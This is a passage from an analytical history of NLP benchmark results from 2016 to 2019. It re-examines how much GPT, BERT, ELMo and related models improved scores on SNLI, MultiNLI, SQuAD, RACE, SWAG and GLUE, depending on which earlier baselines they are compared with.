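Radford and colleagues reported that GPT gained 0.6 points on SNLI, but they compared a single model with ensembles that had scored 89.3%. The best single model in Stanford's list without a fine-tuned language model was a recurrent network by Seonhoon Kim and colleagues (2018), which scored 88.9%, 1.0 points below GPT. An ensemble of that network scored 90.1%, slightly above GPT's 89.9%.

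The 2019 systems were based on BERT or its design. Stanford lists SJRC, which adds information about who did what to whom, at 91.3%, MT-DNN at 91.6% and SemBERT at 91.9%. *StructBERT* claimed a lead of 0.4 points over the previous best, which it took to be SJRC. Its lead over MT-DNN's listed score is 0.1 points.

### MultiNLI: the largest step of 2018 was BERT's

MultiNLI's organisers keep the test labels private and score predictions through public competitions. According to NLP-progress, a website that tracks results in the field, entries on those leaderboards do not correspond to published models, so the table uses scores from papers. For each design, it gives the scores on MultiNLI's matched test set and on SNLI.

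| Date | System | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Sum of word vectors | 64.8 | 80.6 |
| April 2017 | BiLSTM | 66.9 | 81.5 |
| April 2017 | ESIM, Williams and colleagues' version | 72.3 | 86.7 |
| 2017 | ESIM, best published score | 76.3 | 88.0 |
| 2017 | DIIN | 78.8 | 88.0 |
| January 2018 | CAFE | 78.7 | 88.5 |
| April 2018 | SAN | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 82.1 | 89.9 |
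| October 2018 | BERT-large | 86.7 | 90.8 |

DIIN, CAFE and SAN are networks designed to compare sentences, and they use pretrained word vectors. Tay and colleagues built CAFE, which condenses each comparison between matched words into a few numbers and feeds them back into the word vectors. *Stochastic Answer Networks for Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Duh and Gao, 2018) introduced SAN, which revises its answer over five steps and averages the five predictions.

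Before GPT, the record rose from 72.3% to 79.3% in a year. That is more than BERT's gain, but four of the seven points came from a better run of ESIM. Williams and colleagues scored 72.3% with ESIM, and Weissenborn (2017) scored 76.3% with the same design. The first score also seems low compared with the results of a competition that year. The best single entry reached 74.5%, although it encoded each sentence separately and had no attention between them (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017, *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*).

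GPT's gain again depends on which earlier score it is compared with. GPT scored 1.5 points above the 80.6% that OpenAI listed as the previous best, which came from an ensemble of three SANs, and 2.8 points above a single SAN. An ensemble of five CAFE models had scored 80.2%.

BERT-large then gained 4.6 points over GPT and made 26% fewer errors. BERT-base gained 2.5 points over GPT, slightly less than GPT had gained over SAN. In the controlled experiments, about half of BERT-large's lead came from its size. In 2019 RoBERTa added 3.6 points on the development set, not much less than BERT-large had gained over GPT.

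The contrast between MultiNLI and SNLI looks larger than it is because their records start at different times. MultiNLI appeared after attention had become standard, so its record doesn't include the rise of 2015 and 2016. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, ESIM beat the BiLSTM by 5.4 points on MultiNLI and 5.2 on SNLI, so attention helped about equally on both. The later gains were much larger on MultiNLI, where accuracy rose by 10.4 points from ESIM's best score to BERT-large's, compared with 2.8 on SNLI.

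### How much of the difference is a ceiling?

Williams and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, which made strong models hard to tell apart. They built MultiNLI partly for this reason. GPT passed the 89.0% estimate of human accuracy on SNLI in 2018, but BERT passed the 88.7% estimate on MultiNLI only with RoBERTa's improved training.

The writer's own label gives a higher reference point for both corpora. It matches the gold label for 91.2% of SNLI's checked pairs and 92.6% of MultiNLI's. Excluding the roughly 2% of pairs that have no gold label raises these figures to 93.1% for SNLI (91.2 / 98.0) and 94.3% for MultiNLI (92.6 / 98.2). Like the other agreement figures, these are not upper limits for systems. The highest SNLI score in Stanford's list, from 2021, is also 93.1%.

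The next table shows the size of three steps in points, as relative error reduction, and as a share of the gap between the score just before each step and the writers' score.

| Step | Points, SNLI | Points, MultiNLI | Fewer errors, SNLI | Fewer errors, MultiNLI | Gap closed, SNLI | Gap closed, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM to SAN | 0.7 | 3.0 | 6% | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| SAN to GPT | 1.2 | 2.8 | 11% | 14% | 27% | 19% |
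| GPT to BERT-large | 0.9 | 4.6 | 9% | 26% | 28% | 38% |

Measured in points, BERT's gain is five times as large on MultiNLI as on SNLI. The ratio falls to three for relative error reduction and to 1.3 for the share of the gap closed. Most of the contrast therefore disappears once the measure allows for labels that other annotators rejected. The remaining difference is uncertain, because a change of one standard error (0.4 points) in BERT's SNLI score would change its share of the gap there by about 12 percentage points.

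The gain was also smaller on SNLI than on MultiNLI in a controlled experiment. Liu, Duh and Gao compared SAN with an otherwise identical version that answers in a single step. On the development sets, the five-step version scored 1.2 points higher on MultiNLI and 0.4 points higher on SNLI.

The remaining errors on SNLI were also most common where people disagreed. On the development set, the better of Parikh and colleagues' networks correctly labelled 92.1% of entailment pairs, 86.7% of contradictions and 83.7% of neutral pairs, the class on which Bowman and colleagues' workers had agreed least.

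### Did the variety of genres matter too?

MultiNLI's text is harder than SNLI's. Its first sentences average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. Negation occurs in 31% of its development pairs, compared with 5% of SNLI's. Words such as "can" and "should" occur in 28%, and verbs of belief such as "know" and "think" in 19%, compared with less than 1% for each in SNLI. Annotators agreed about as often on both datasets, so unclear labels can't explain why systems started so much lower on MultiNLI.

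None of these explains the gap on its own, and neither does any one difficult genre. ESIM scored between 69% and 76% on each group of pairs that Williams and colleagues marked in this way, close to its overall 72%. Its accuracy by genre ranged from 67.9% on articles from the magazine *Slate* to 74.8% on government documents, and even the highest of these was 12 points below its accuracy on photo captions.

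Unfamiliar genres barely lowered accuracy either. ESIM scored 72.3% on the genres it had trained on and 72.1% on the others, and BERT-large scored 86.7% and 85.9%. MultiNLI is difficult because of the range of vocabulary, sentence types and background knowledge in ordinary English. Pretraining on books and Wikipedia probably teaches a network more of this than the half a million caption pairs in SNLI do, which would explain why pretrained models still had more to gain on MultiNLI.

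Models score higher on SNLI when their training data includes image captions. When Williams and colleagues trained ESIM only on MultiNLI, it scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below the version trained on captions. Adding a sample of SNLI pairs to the training data raised the SNLI score to 79.7% but left MultiNLI accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.4%.

### Predicting the label from one sentence

In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues gave a classifier only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, the one a crowdworker had written. It still predicted the label far more often than the 34.3% achieved by always choosing the most common label. This is possible because about 2,500 workers wrote the 570,000 sentences, more than 200 each on average, and each label called for a different kind of caption. A few workers reused one sentence for many photos, and in both SNLI and MultiNLI, sentences with negation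 are more often contradictions. Part of every SNLI score can therefore come from recognising how workers phrase a false or merely possible caption, without working out how two sentences relate. Radford and colleagues took GPT's gains on entailment tests as evidence that it could "better reason over multiple sentences", but an SNLI gain of 0.6 points over earlier ensembles can't establish that on its own. SNLI scores still show which system predicts the dataset's labels better. A claim about understanding needs test pairs on which these habits don't help, and the Stanford NLP Group now distributes a harder subset of the SNLI test set from Gururangan and colleagues' study for that purpose.

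## How did reading comprehension scores move from 2016 to 2019?

Scores changed differently on each of the main reading comprehension tests. On SQuAD, an ensemble had scored above the human estimate before BERT, which raised the record by only 1.5 points. On RACE, scores rose in several large steps that continued after BERT. On SWAG, a 2018 test of choosing the likely next event, GPT made the largest gain.

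### SQuAD: most of the rise came in the first months

The table gives F1 on SQuAD 1.1, for which the human estimate is 91.2. McCann and colleagues list the BiDAF and R-NET scores.

| Date | System | F1 | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | 51.0 | validation set |
| Late 2016 | BiDAF | 77.3 | validation set |
| 2017 | R-NET | 79.5 | validation set |
| August 2017 | McCann and colleagues' network with CoVe | 79.9 | validation set |
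| Early 2018 | BiDAF-style network with ELMo | 85.8 | test set |
| 2018 | nlnet (ensemble) | 91.7 | test set |
| October 2018 | BERT-large | 91.8 | test set |
| October 2018 | BERT-large (ensemble of seven) | 93.2 | test set |

Mixing validation and test scores makes little difference, because the ELMo network scored 85.6 on the validation set and BERT-large scored 91.1, both within a point of their test scores.

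Rajpurkar and colleagues built the logistic regression model from 180 million features, such as the words that a question shares with a sentence. It found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its difficulty was in picking the exact phrase. It considered only phrases that a parser marks as grammatical units, which ruled out 22.7% of the correct answers. It did best on dates (72.1 F1) and much worse on whole clauses (34.3 F1).

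Neural networks soon did far better. One reached an F1 of 70.3 within four months of SQuAD's release, and by November 2016 the best published model cited in *NewsQA* had reached 77.8. That was within three points of *NewsQA*'s own, much lower estimate of human F1 (80.7).

BiDAF uses attention to relate the paragraph's words to the question's words, which Wang (2019), in *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension*, calls mutual-matching attention. It then scores each position as a possible start or end of the answer. R-NET added self-matching attention, in which the paragraph's words also attend to each other.

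BiDAF closed 65% of the gap between logistic regression and the human estimate (26.3 of 40.2 points), and GloVe word vectors were its only pretrained part. The same vectors added 10.6 points to McCann and colleagues' network on SQuAD.

The network with CoVe scored 2.6 F1 points higher than BiDAF, and the network with ELMo scored 5.9 points higher than the network with CoVe. Adding ELMo accounted for 4.7 of those 5.9 points in the controlled comparison, and a stronger task network accounted for the other 1.2.

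### Did BERT gain 1.5 points or six?

Devlin and colleagues report that BERT's ensemble beat nlnet's by 1.5 points on SQuAD. They copied the leaderboard on 10 December 2018, two months after BERT's release, so we can't tell from the date alone whether nlnet's score came first. But they treat that score as the record BERT broke, and other systems had beaten the human estimate on exact match by mid-2018.

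The gain looks very different against other systems.

| Earlier system | Its F1 | BERT-large | Points gained | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble on the leaderboard | 91.7 | 93.2 (ensemble) | 1.5 | 18% |
| Best single model on the leaderboard | 90.5 | 91.8 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Published ensemble (R.M. Reader) | 88.5 | 93.2 (ensemble) | 4.7 | 41% |
| Published single model (with ELMo) | 85.8 | 91.8 | 6.0 | 42% |

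The 90.5 for the best single system before BERT is calculated from the 1.3-point lead that Devlin and colleagues report for their single model. It is 4.7 points above the ELMo network. Nobody outside the teams could fully explain that rise, because the top entries had no up-to-date public descriptions and entrants could train on any public data. A history that uses only published papers therefore credits BERT with the full six-point gain over ELMo, although unpublished systems had already achieved most of it.

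Before fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues also fine-tuned it on TriviaQA, another set of questions with supporting text. This added 0.2 points to the single model's validation score and 0.4 to the ensemble's. Combining seven models raised the test score by 1.4 points, almost as much as BERT's whole lead over nlnet.

On exact match, the single BERT-large scored 85.1%, below the 86.0% of nlnet's ensemble, while BERT's own ensemble scored 87.4%. BERT-base, which is the same size as GPT, scored 88.5 F1 on the validation set. Even if its test score had been slightly higher, as BERT-large's was, BERT-base as published would probably have fallen about a point short of the best single model on the leaderboard and not set a SQuAD record.

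Passing the human estimate also didn't mean that systems could read as well as people. Wang reports that many models did significantly worse on versions of SQuAD in which researchers had added a distracting sentence to each paragraph.

### RACE: large steps before and after BERT

RACE has separate middle-school and high-school questions. The scores in the table are test-set accuracy, and random guessing gives about 25%.

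| Date | System | All | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Best network in Lai and colleagues' tests | 44.1 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| November 2017 | Dynamic Fusion Net (ensemble of nine) | 51.2 | 55.6 | 49.4 |
| March 2018 | BiAttention MRU (ensemble of nine) | 53.3 | 60.2 | 50.3 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 59.0 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| October 2018 | BERT-base | 65.0 | 71.7 | 62.3 |
| October 2018 | BERT-large | 72.0 | 76.6 | 70.1 |
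| June 2019 | XLNet | 81.7 | 85.4 | 80.2 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 83.2 | 86.5 | 81.3 |

Radford and colleagues reported a gain of 5.7 points for GPT, but they again compared a single model with an ensemble, so the gain over a single earlier model was probably larger. BERT-base, which is the same size as GPT, scored 6.0 points higher than GPT, and BERT-large scored 7.0 points higher than BERT-base. BERT-large therefore scored 13.0 points higher than GPT and made 32% fewer errors. RoBERTa then made 40% fewer errors than BERT-large, so the largest relative improvement on this test came after BERT.

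BERT's RACE scores are less certain than the others because Devlin and colleagues did not report any. The BERT-base score comes from *MPNet* (2020). *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020) traces the BERT-large score to Pan and colleagues (2019), who used a different training procedure. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) gives 75.1% for the best of three BERT-large variants, 3.1 points above the score used here. Using that figure would raise BERT's gain to 16.1 points and reduce RoBERTa's to 8.1.

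Yang and colleagues designed XLNet to use context on both sides of a word without hiding any words behind a marker. For each passage, training picks a random order z of the positions, and the network predicts each word from the words that come earlier in that order:

maximise E_z [ Σₜ log P(x_{zₜ} | x_{z₁}, …, x_{zₜ₋₁}) ]

Suppose the prediction order for "my dog is hairy" is "hairy", "dog", "my", "is". The network predicts "dog" from "hairy" alone, and "is" from the other three words. The words keep their normal positions in the sentence. In practice the network predicts only the last words in each order, where it has the most context.

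When trained on the same text as BERT, XLNet scored 77.4% on RACE, 2.3 points above the best BERT-large variant, and 94.0 F1 on SQuAD, against 92.8 for BERT. Training on more text raised its RACE score to 81.7%, so much of XLNet's lead in the table comes from something other than its new pretraining task. MPNet, which also changed BERT's pretraining task, gained 5.7 points on RACE (from 70.4% to 76.1%) when its pretraining text grew from 16 to 160 GB. The same increase added only 0.3 points to RoBERTa's MultiNLI score when the number of training steps was held fixed. Extra text may help more on RACE than on MultiNLI, but XLNet and MPNet may also have trained for longer in the runs with more text.

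BERT-large came close to the crowdworkers' score of 73.3%. It slightly beat them on the high-school questions (70.1% against 69.4%) but was well behind on the middle-school ones (76.6% against 85.1%). Lai and colleagues doubted that every worker had read the longer passages carefully, so the high-school result probably reflects the workers' effort more than BERT's ability. RoBERTa scored 83.2%, which was 9.9 points above the crowdworkers and 11.3 points below 94.5%, the share of questions that Lai and colleagues judged valid.

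### SWAG: GPT made the largest step

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) builds its questions from pairs of consecutive video captions. A system receives the first caption and the opening noun phrase of the second, then chooses among four endings. For "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending is "is in the crowd, watching the dancers". SWAG has 113,000 such questions.

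The researchers wanted to avoid the kind of giveaway wording found in SNLI, so they had a language model write the wrong endings and then filtered them:

1. An LSTM language model, pretrained on books and then trained on video captions, generated 1,023 endings for each context.
2. A group of simple classifiers learned to tell the real endings from the generated ones by their style, for example from their length and choice of words.
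3. The program replaced generated endings that were easy to spot with ones that fooled the classifiers, and repeated the process until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% almost to chance.
4. Crowdworkers checked the results and removed endings that were gibberish or as good as the real one.

The table gives test accuracy.

| System | SWAG | Points gained | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
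| ESIM with GloVe | 52.7 | – | – |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | 6.5 | 14% |
| GPT | 78.0 | 18.8 | 46% |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 8.3 | 38% |

GPT gained more than twice as many points as BERT, though their relative error reductions are closer. GPT's score comes from Devlin and colleagues' comparison with BERT, because SWAG appeared two months after GPT. BERT-base scored 81.6% on the validation set, 3.6 points above GPT's test score, so more than half of BERT-large's lead over GPT again came from its size.

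BERT-large's score is about the same as people's. A single crowdworker answered 82.8% of questions correctly, an expert 85%, and a majority vote of five workers 88%. These human scores come from only 100 questions, so the 88% figure has a standard error of about three points.

### Why the three tests rose so differently

GPT has no published score on SQuAD. One likely reason is that its left-to-right design works much better for multiple choice, where the last token can attend to a whole option, than for marking where an answer starts. Devlin and colleagues' left-to-right version of BERT scored 77.8 F1 on SQuAD, about the level BiDAF had reached in 2016. The SQuAD record therefore went directly from models using frozen features to BERT.

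The tests also differed in how long specialists had worked on them. SQuAD had been public for more than two years when BERT arrived and had a busy leaderboard, while SWAG was two months old. The only SWAG scores GPT had to beat were baselines run by Zellers and colleagues, the best of which used ESIM, a network built for entailment. A network designed for SWAG might have narrowed GPT's lead. SQuAD scores had also risen by 26.3 points soon after its release, from logistic regression to BiDAF, without a pretrained language model.

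SWAG also requires knowledge that its short contexts don't supply. In one question, an old man rides a small bumper car, and several people then "get stuck with other bumper cars". ESIM with ELMo chose an ending in which they get in the parking lot. Pretraining on thousands of books can teach a network which events tend to follow each other. On RACE, more than half of the questions need some reasoning, and a few also need simple outside knowledge, such as the arithmetic to work out that a park open from 8 am to 5 pm is open for nine hours. On SQuAD, the answer is always in the paragraph, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that only 13.6% of a sample of questions required combining several sentences.

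Some of GPT's 18.8-point gain on SWAG may have come from recognising text written by a weaker language model. When ESIM was given only the second sentence, without the caption before it, replacing GloVe with ELMo raised accuracy by 10.6 points (from 35.1% to 45.7%), compared with 6.5 points when the caption was included. ELMo's advantage without the caption must come from the candidate sentences, either because some would be implausible in any context or because their wording shows that a machine wrote them. Zellers and colleagues thought that subtle clues probably remained, since their filter had used only simple classifiers, and suggested running it again with better models. Devlin and colleagues did not test GPT or BERT without the caption, so we can't tell how much of GPT's gain came from such clues.

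How much room a test leaves matters too, and SQuAD 2.0 shows this fairly directly. It adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, and systems have to recognise them. BERT treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the marker that opens the input. If C is the final vector for that marker, the score for not answering is

s_null = S · C + E · C

and BERT gives an answer only if its best span scores more than s_null + τ, where Devlin and colleagues chose the threshold τ on the validation set. BERT-large scored 83.1 F1, 5.1 points above the previous best system's 78.0, with 23% fewer errors. Its gain on SQuAD 1.1 had been 1.5 points and 18%. The questions and paragraphs come from the same source, but on SQuAD 2.0 the previous best was 11.5 points below the human estimate of 89.5, while on SQuAD 1.1 it was already half a point above it.

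## What did the GLUE leaderboard record in 2018?

Before GLUE, sentiment, entailment and reading comprehension had separate tests, and researchers chose which earlier scores to compare a new system with. GLUE, which Wang and colleagues released in early 2018, gave them a common score. A BiLSTM with GloVe vectors scored 63.9, GPT 72.8 and BERT-large 80.5. BERT's published lead over GPT is seven to eight points however it is calculated, but GPT's gain ranges from 1.1 to 6.3 points, depending on which earlier system it is compared with.

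### Nine tasks and one average

| Task | What a system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Do two questions on Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
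| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 5,700 | 1,400 | two correlations |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy, matched and mismatched |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Is this the right referent for the pronoun? | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

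When a task has two scores, GLUE averages them before computing the overall score, so every task counts equally. One WNLI test sentence therefore counts as much as about 137 MultiNLI pairs and changes the overall score by 0.08 points.

CoLA also has an outsized effect, because of its scale. If TP and TN are the numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that a system labels correctly, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, the Matthews correlation is

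(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

On CoLA, a perfect system scores 1 (100 on GLUE's scale) and uninformed guessing scores 0. Guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task gets 50% accuracy, so the range between guessing and a perfect score is about twice as wide on CoLA.

To get a test score, researchers uploaded their predictions to GLUE's website, which allowed two submissions a day to prevent them from tuning systems to the test set. The test labels for CoLA, QQP, MultiNLI and WNLI had never been public.

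### An independent check on CoVe and ELMo

Wang and colleagues tested CoVe and ELMo in networks that the inventors of neither method had designed. Their baseline is a two-layer BiLSTM that turns each sentence into one vector. For a pair of sentences with vectors u and v, a small classifier receives

[u; v; |u − v|; u ∗ v]

where ∗ multiplies the vectors number by number. A second version adds attention between the sentences. The researchers trained each version in two ways, with a separate network for every task and with one encoder shared by all nine. The table gives the average test scores.

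| Network | Separate networks | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with GloVe | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| With CoVe added | 64.0 | 62.9 |
| With ELMo instead of GloVe | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| BiLSTM with attention and GloVe | 63.9 | 65.6 |
| With CoVe added | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| With ELMo instead of GloVe | 66.5 | 70.0 |

Simply averaging a sentence's GloVe vectors scored 58.9. Skip-thought's frozen sentence vectors scored 61.3 and InferSent's 63.9.

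CoVe's 0.1-point gain with separate networks is a rounding effect, since the nine task scores have the same total with and without it. In the other three comparisons, CoVe lowered the average by 0.7 to 2.5 points. ELMo raised it by 2.5 to 4.4 points.

With a separate network for each task, ELMo raised the average score by 2.5 points. Of that gain, 2.1 points came from CoLA, where the score rose from 15.7 to 35.0. The other eight tasks gained only 0.3 points on average, and scores on QNLI, RTE and STS-B fell by two to four points. With a shared encoder and attention, ELMo helped on more tasks, with gains of 7.4 points on SST-2, 6.4 on MultiNLI and 5.5 on QNLI.

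GLUE's results agree closely with the researchers' own experiments on the same tests. CoVe added 2.6 points on SST-2 in GLUE and 2.7 in McCann and colleagues' experiment. ELMo added 2.6 points on MultiNLI's matched set, the same gain that Peters and colleagues later measured with a stronger network. GLUE's averages still look worse than the original papers' results, in which CoVe gained 1.5 points on average over seven tests and ELMo gained 0.7 to 4.7 points on each of six.

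The choice of tasks explains part of the shortfall. Both methods had improved scores most on SQuAD, which GLUE includes only in a simplified form, QNLI. GLUE also has several small datasets on which these networks learned little. Networks trained separately for each task scored between 50.1% and 53.5% on RTE, one of those datasets, which is close to guessing.

The lack of tuning probably explains much of the rest. Wang and colleagues used the same training settings for every task and warned that the separate networks "do not generally represent the state of the art". CoVe lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 5.9 points in the plain BiLSTM, although it had slightly improved SNLI accuracy when Peters and colleagues tested it with ESIM. A loss that large seems more likely to come from a training problem than from harmful information in the vectors. The networks also used ELMo in place of GloVe, while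 Peters and colleagues had added it to the usual word vectors. GLUE's result is good evidence that neither method worked well without adjustment, but weaker evidence of how well they could work at their best.

### Two versions of the baselines

Radford and colleagues compared GPT's 72.8 with a previous best of 68.9, not 70.0. Both figures belong to the same design, the shared BiLSTM with attention and ELMo, but 68.9 comes from the first version of the leaderboard. (The GPT paper's introduction gives the gain on GLUE as 5.5%, but its own table implies 3.9 points.)

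Between the versions, Wang and colleagues re-released QNLI because a flaw in the original let systems solve it as an easier task. They also replaced all the baselines' WNLI predictions with the most common label, since none of the networks had done better than always predicting that label. The separately trained BiLSTMs' scores changed only on these two tasks.

| Separate networks | First version | Later version |
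|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with GloVe | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| With CoVe | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| With ELMo | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| ELMo's gain | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The plain BiLSTM's QNLI score rose from 60.8% to 75.7%, while the ELMo network's rose only from 69.4% to 71.7%. ELMo's effect on that task changed from a gain of 8.6 points to a loss of 4.0, enough to remove a third of its average gain.

The change to QNLI doesn't affect the comparison between GPT and BERT, because both have published scores on the original version. It changes how either model compares with the 70.0 baseline, though probably not by much. BERT-large scored 1.6 points higher on the new test set than on the original, which would add 0.2 to its average.

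### Which earlier system should GPT have to beat?

Devlin and colleagues used another average in the BERT paper. They left out WNLI, on which every trained system submitted to GLUE had scored below the 65.1% obtained by always choosing the most common label. They also counted MultiNLI twice, once for each of its test sets. On this average, GPT scored 75.1, BERT-base 79.6 and BERT-large 82.1.

| Earlier system | Its score | GPT's gain | BERT-large's gain |
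|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system on each task (BERT paper's average) | 74.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo (BERT paper's average) | 71.0 | 4.1 | 11.1 |
| Best baseline, later version (official average) | 70.0 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Best baseline, first version (official average) | 68.9 | 3.9 | 11.6 |

The 74.0 combines the best score on each task, whichever system achieved it, so a general method that scores higher has beaten a collection of specialized systems. The other rows are scores for earlier general methods.

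The scores by task show where GPT's 1.1 points came from. MRPC and QQP scores are F1, and MultiNLI scores are for the matched set. The last column gives human scores from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which collected them for all of GLUE.

| Task | Best earlier system | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
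| SST-2 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| STS-B | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| QQP | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
| QNLI | 82.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| RTE | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 93.6 |

For the first four tasks, the best earlier score came from a system outside GLUE, such as the sparse LSTM on SST-2. For the last four, it came from one of GLUE's own untuned baselines, which were much easier to beat. GPT's lead over the specialists came entirely from its 10.4-point gain on CoLA. On the other tasks, it was very slightly behind them on average.

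The BERT paper's STS-B column also understates GPT's gain, because it compares the earlier system's Pearson correlation (81.0) with GPT's Spearman correlation (80.0). GPT's Pearson correlation was 82.0, and using it would raise the average gain from 1.1 to 1.4 points.

BERT-large beat the best earlier system on all eight tasks. Its lead averaged about 4 points on the four tasks with outside competition and about 13 on the other four, so its 8.1-point gain overstates its progress over specialist systems.

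### CoLA and RTE

CoLA and RTE together supplied almost half of BERT-large's seven-point lead over GPT, although they have only 11,000 training examples between them.

On CoLA, the average of GloVe vectors, which ignores word order and so can't distinguish a sentence from a shuffled version of it, scored 0. Scores rose by at least ten points at each step from the plain BiLSTM to ELMo, GPT and then BERT-large. This fits the evidence from frozen encoders that language modelling is especially good at teaching syntax. However, most of these gains may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. CoLA accounted for 5.0 of the 16.6 points gained on the official average between the plain BiLSTM and BERT-large.

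GPT did worst on RTE, scoring 56.0%, where guessing would score about 50%. A BiLSTM with attention scored 61.7%. It had no contextual vectors, but it shared its encoder across all the GLUE tasks, including MultiNLI's 393,000 entailment pairs, whereas GPT learned RTE from 2,490 examples alone. Radford and colleagues expected training on several tasks to help GPT too, and Phang and colleagues later improved its RTE score by adding a training stage.

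*Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) introduced MT-DNN, which starts from BERT and trains it on many tasks jointly. A spring 2019 version scored 85.1% on RTE, 15 points above BERT-large. This gain was slightly larger than BERT's gain over GPT, and Nangia and Bowman attributed it mainly to the extra labelled data from MultiNLI.

### The human estimate, and when systems passed it

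To estimate human performance, Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test examples (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer. The average score was 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate because the workers had so little training. On CoLA, for example, the workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

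BERT-large scored 6.6 points below the human estimate. WNLI accounts for 3.4 of those points, but BERT-large had no real result on that task because Devlin and colleagues submitted the most common label for every sentence. RTE accounts for another 2.6 points. On the other seven tasks, people led by only 0.6 points on average, and BERT-large beat them on MRPC, QQP and QNLI.

The comparison is least fair on QQP, where people scored 59.5 F1 and BERT-large 72.1. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, whereas BERT could learn the labelling patterns from 364,000 examples. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the test examples on which all five workers agreed, people's lead over BERT on the GLUE average grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

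With at most 5,000 training examples per task, BERT-large averaged 75.8, above GPT's score with all the data. With at most 1,000, it averaged 70.7, about the same as GLUE's best baseline of 2018. BERT therefore needed far fewer labeled examples than earlier systems, though far more than the 20 that people saw.

Systems passed the human estimate eight months after BERT appeared. MT-DNN reached 82.7 in February 2019, and the best score on the leaderboard was 83.9 on 24 May. Microsoft, whose researchers built MT-DNN, reported that a new version scored 87.6 on 6 June.

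MT-DNN passed the human estimate only because of its gain on WNLI, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. One WNLI sentence says that city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to work out who feared it. Microsoft's researchers built a separate method for such pronouns, which compares the pronoun with each candidate in meaning, and raised the WNLI score from 65.1% to 89.0%. That added 2.7 points to MT-DNN's average, which would otherwise have been about 84.9, below the human estimate.

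*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor to GLUE, reports that XLNet had raised the GLUE record to 88.4 by early July 2019. It also gives scores of 63.7 for the best baseline without joint training or any pretraining beyond word vectors, 66.5 for a network with ELMo, 72.8 for GPT and 80.2 for BERT. The human score was 87.1, so ELMo closed 12% of the gap between that baseline and human performance, GPT a further 27% and BERT a further 32%.

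This history leaves out the shared BiLSTM with attention and ELMo, which scored 70.0. Including it reverses the shares of the two earlier steps, giving 27% to the ELMo network and 12% to GPT, and leaves BERT's share unchanged.

A system that passed the human average on GLUE did not necessarily understand language as well as people do. GLUE includes a diagnostic set of entailment pairs that test particular skills, such as handling negation and quantifiers. On a scale like CoLA's, six language researchers averaged 0.80 on this set, and the best system in 2019 scored 0.42. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticised the field for treating GLUE as a general marker of progress.

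*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that the human baselines for such benchmarks, including the one for RTE, are unreliable. The human score is also based on a majority vote of five people, so it probably overstates what an individual worker with the same training would score.

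## Did task-specific architectures stop paying off?

BERT set its GLUE scores with one network and a small new output layer for each task, while many of the systems it beat were designed for a single task. A common conclusion is that better pretraining made such designs unnecessary. If so, the difference in scores between a plain network and a specialised one with the same pretrained input should shrink as that input improves. It did shrink to almost nothing on most tests once researchers fine-tuned Transformers, but specialised layers usually kept adding several points when the vectors were frozen.

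### How ESIM compares two sentences

ESIM, the entailment network behind many of the scores in earlier sections, is a good example of a specialised design. In *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) built it in four steps.

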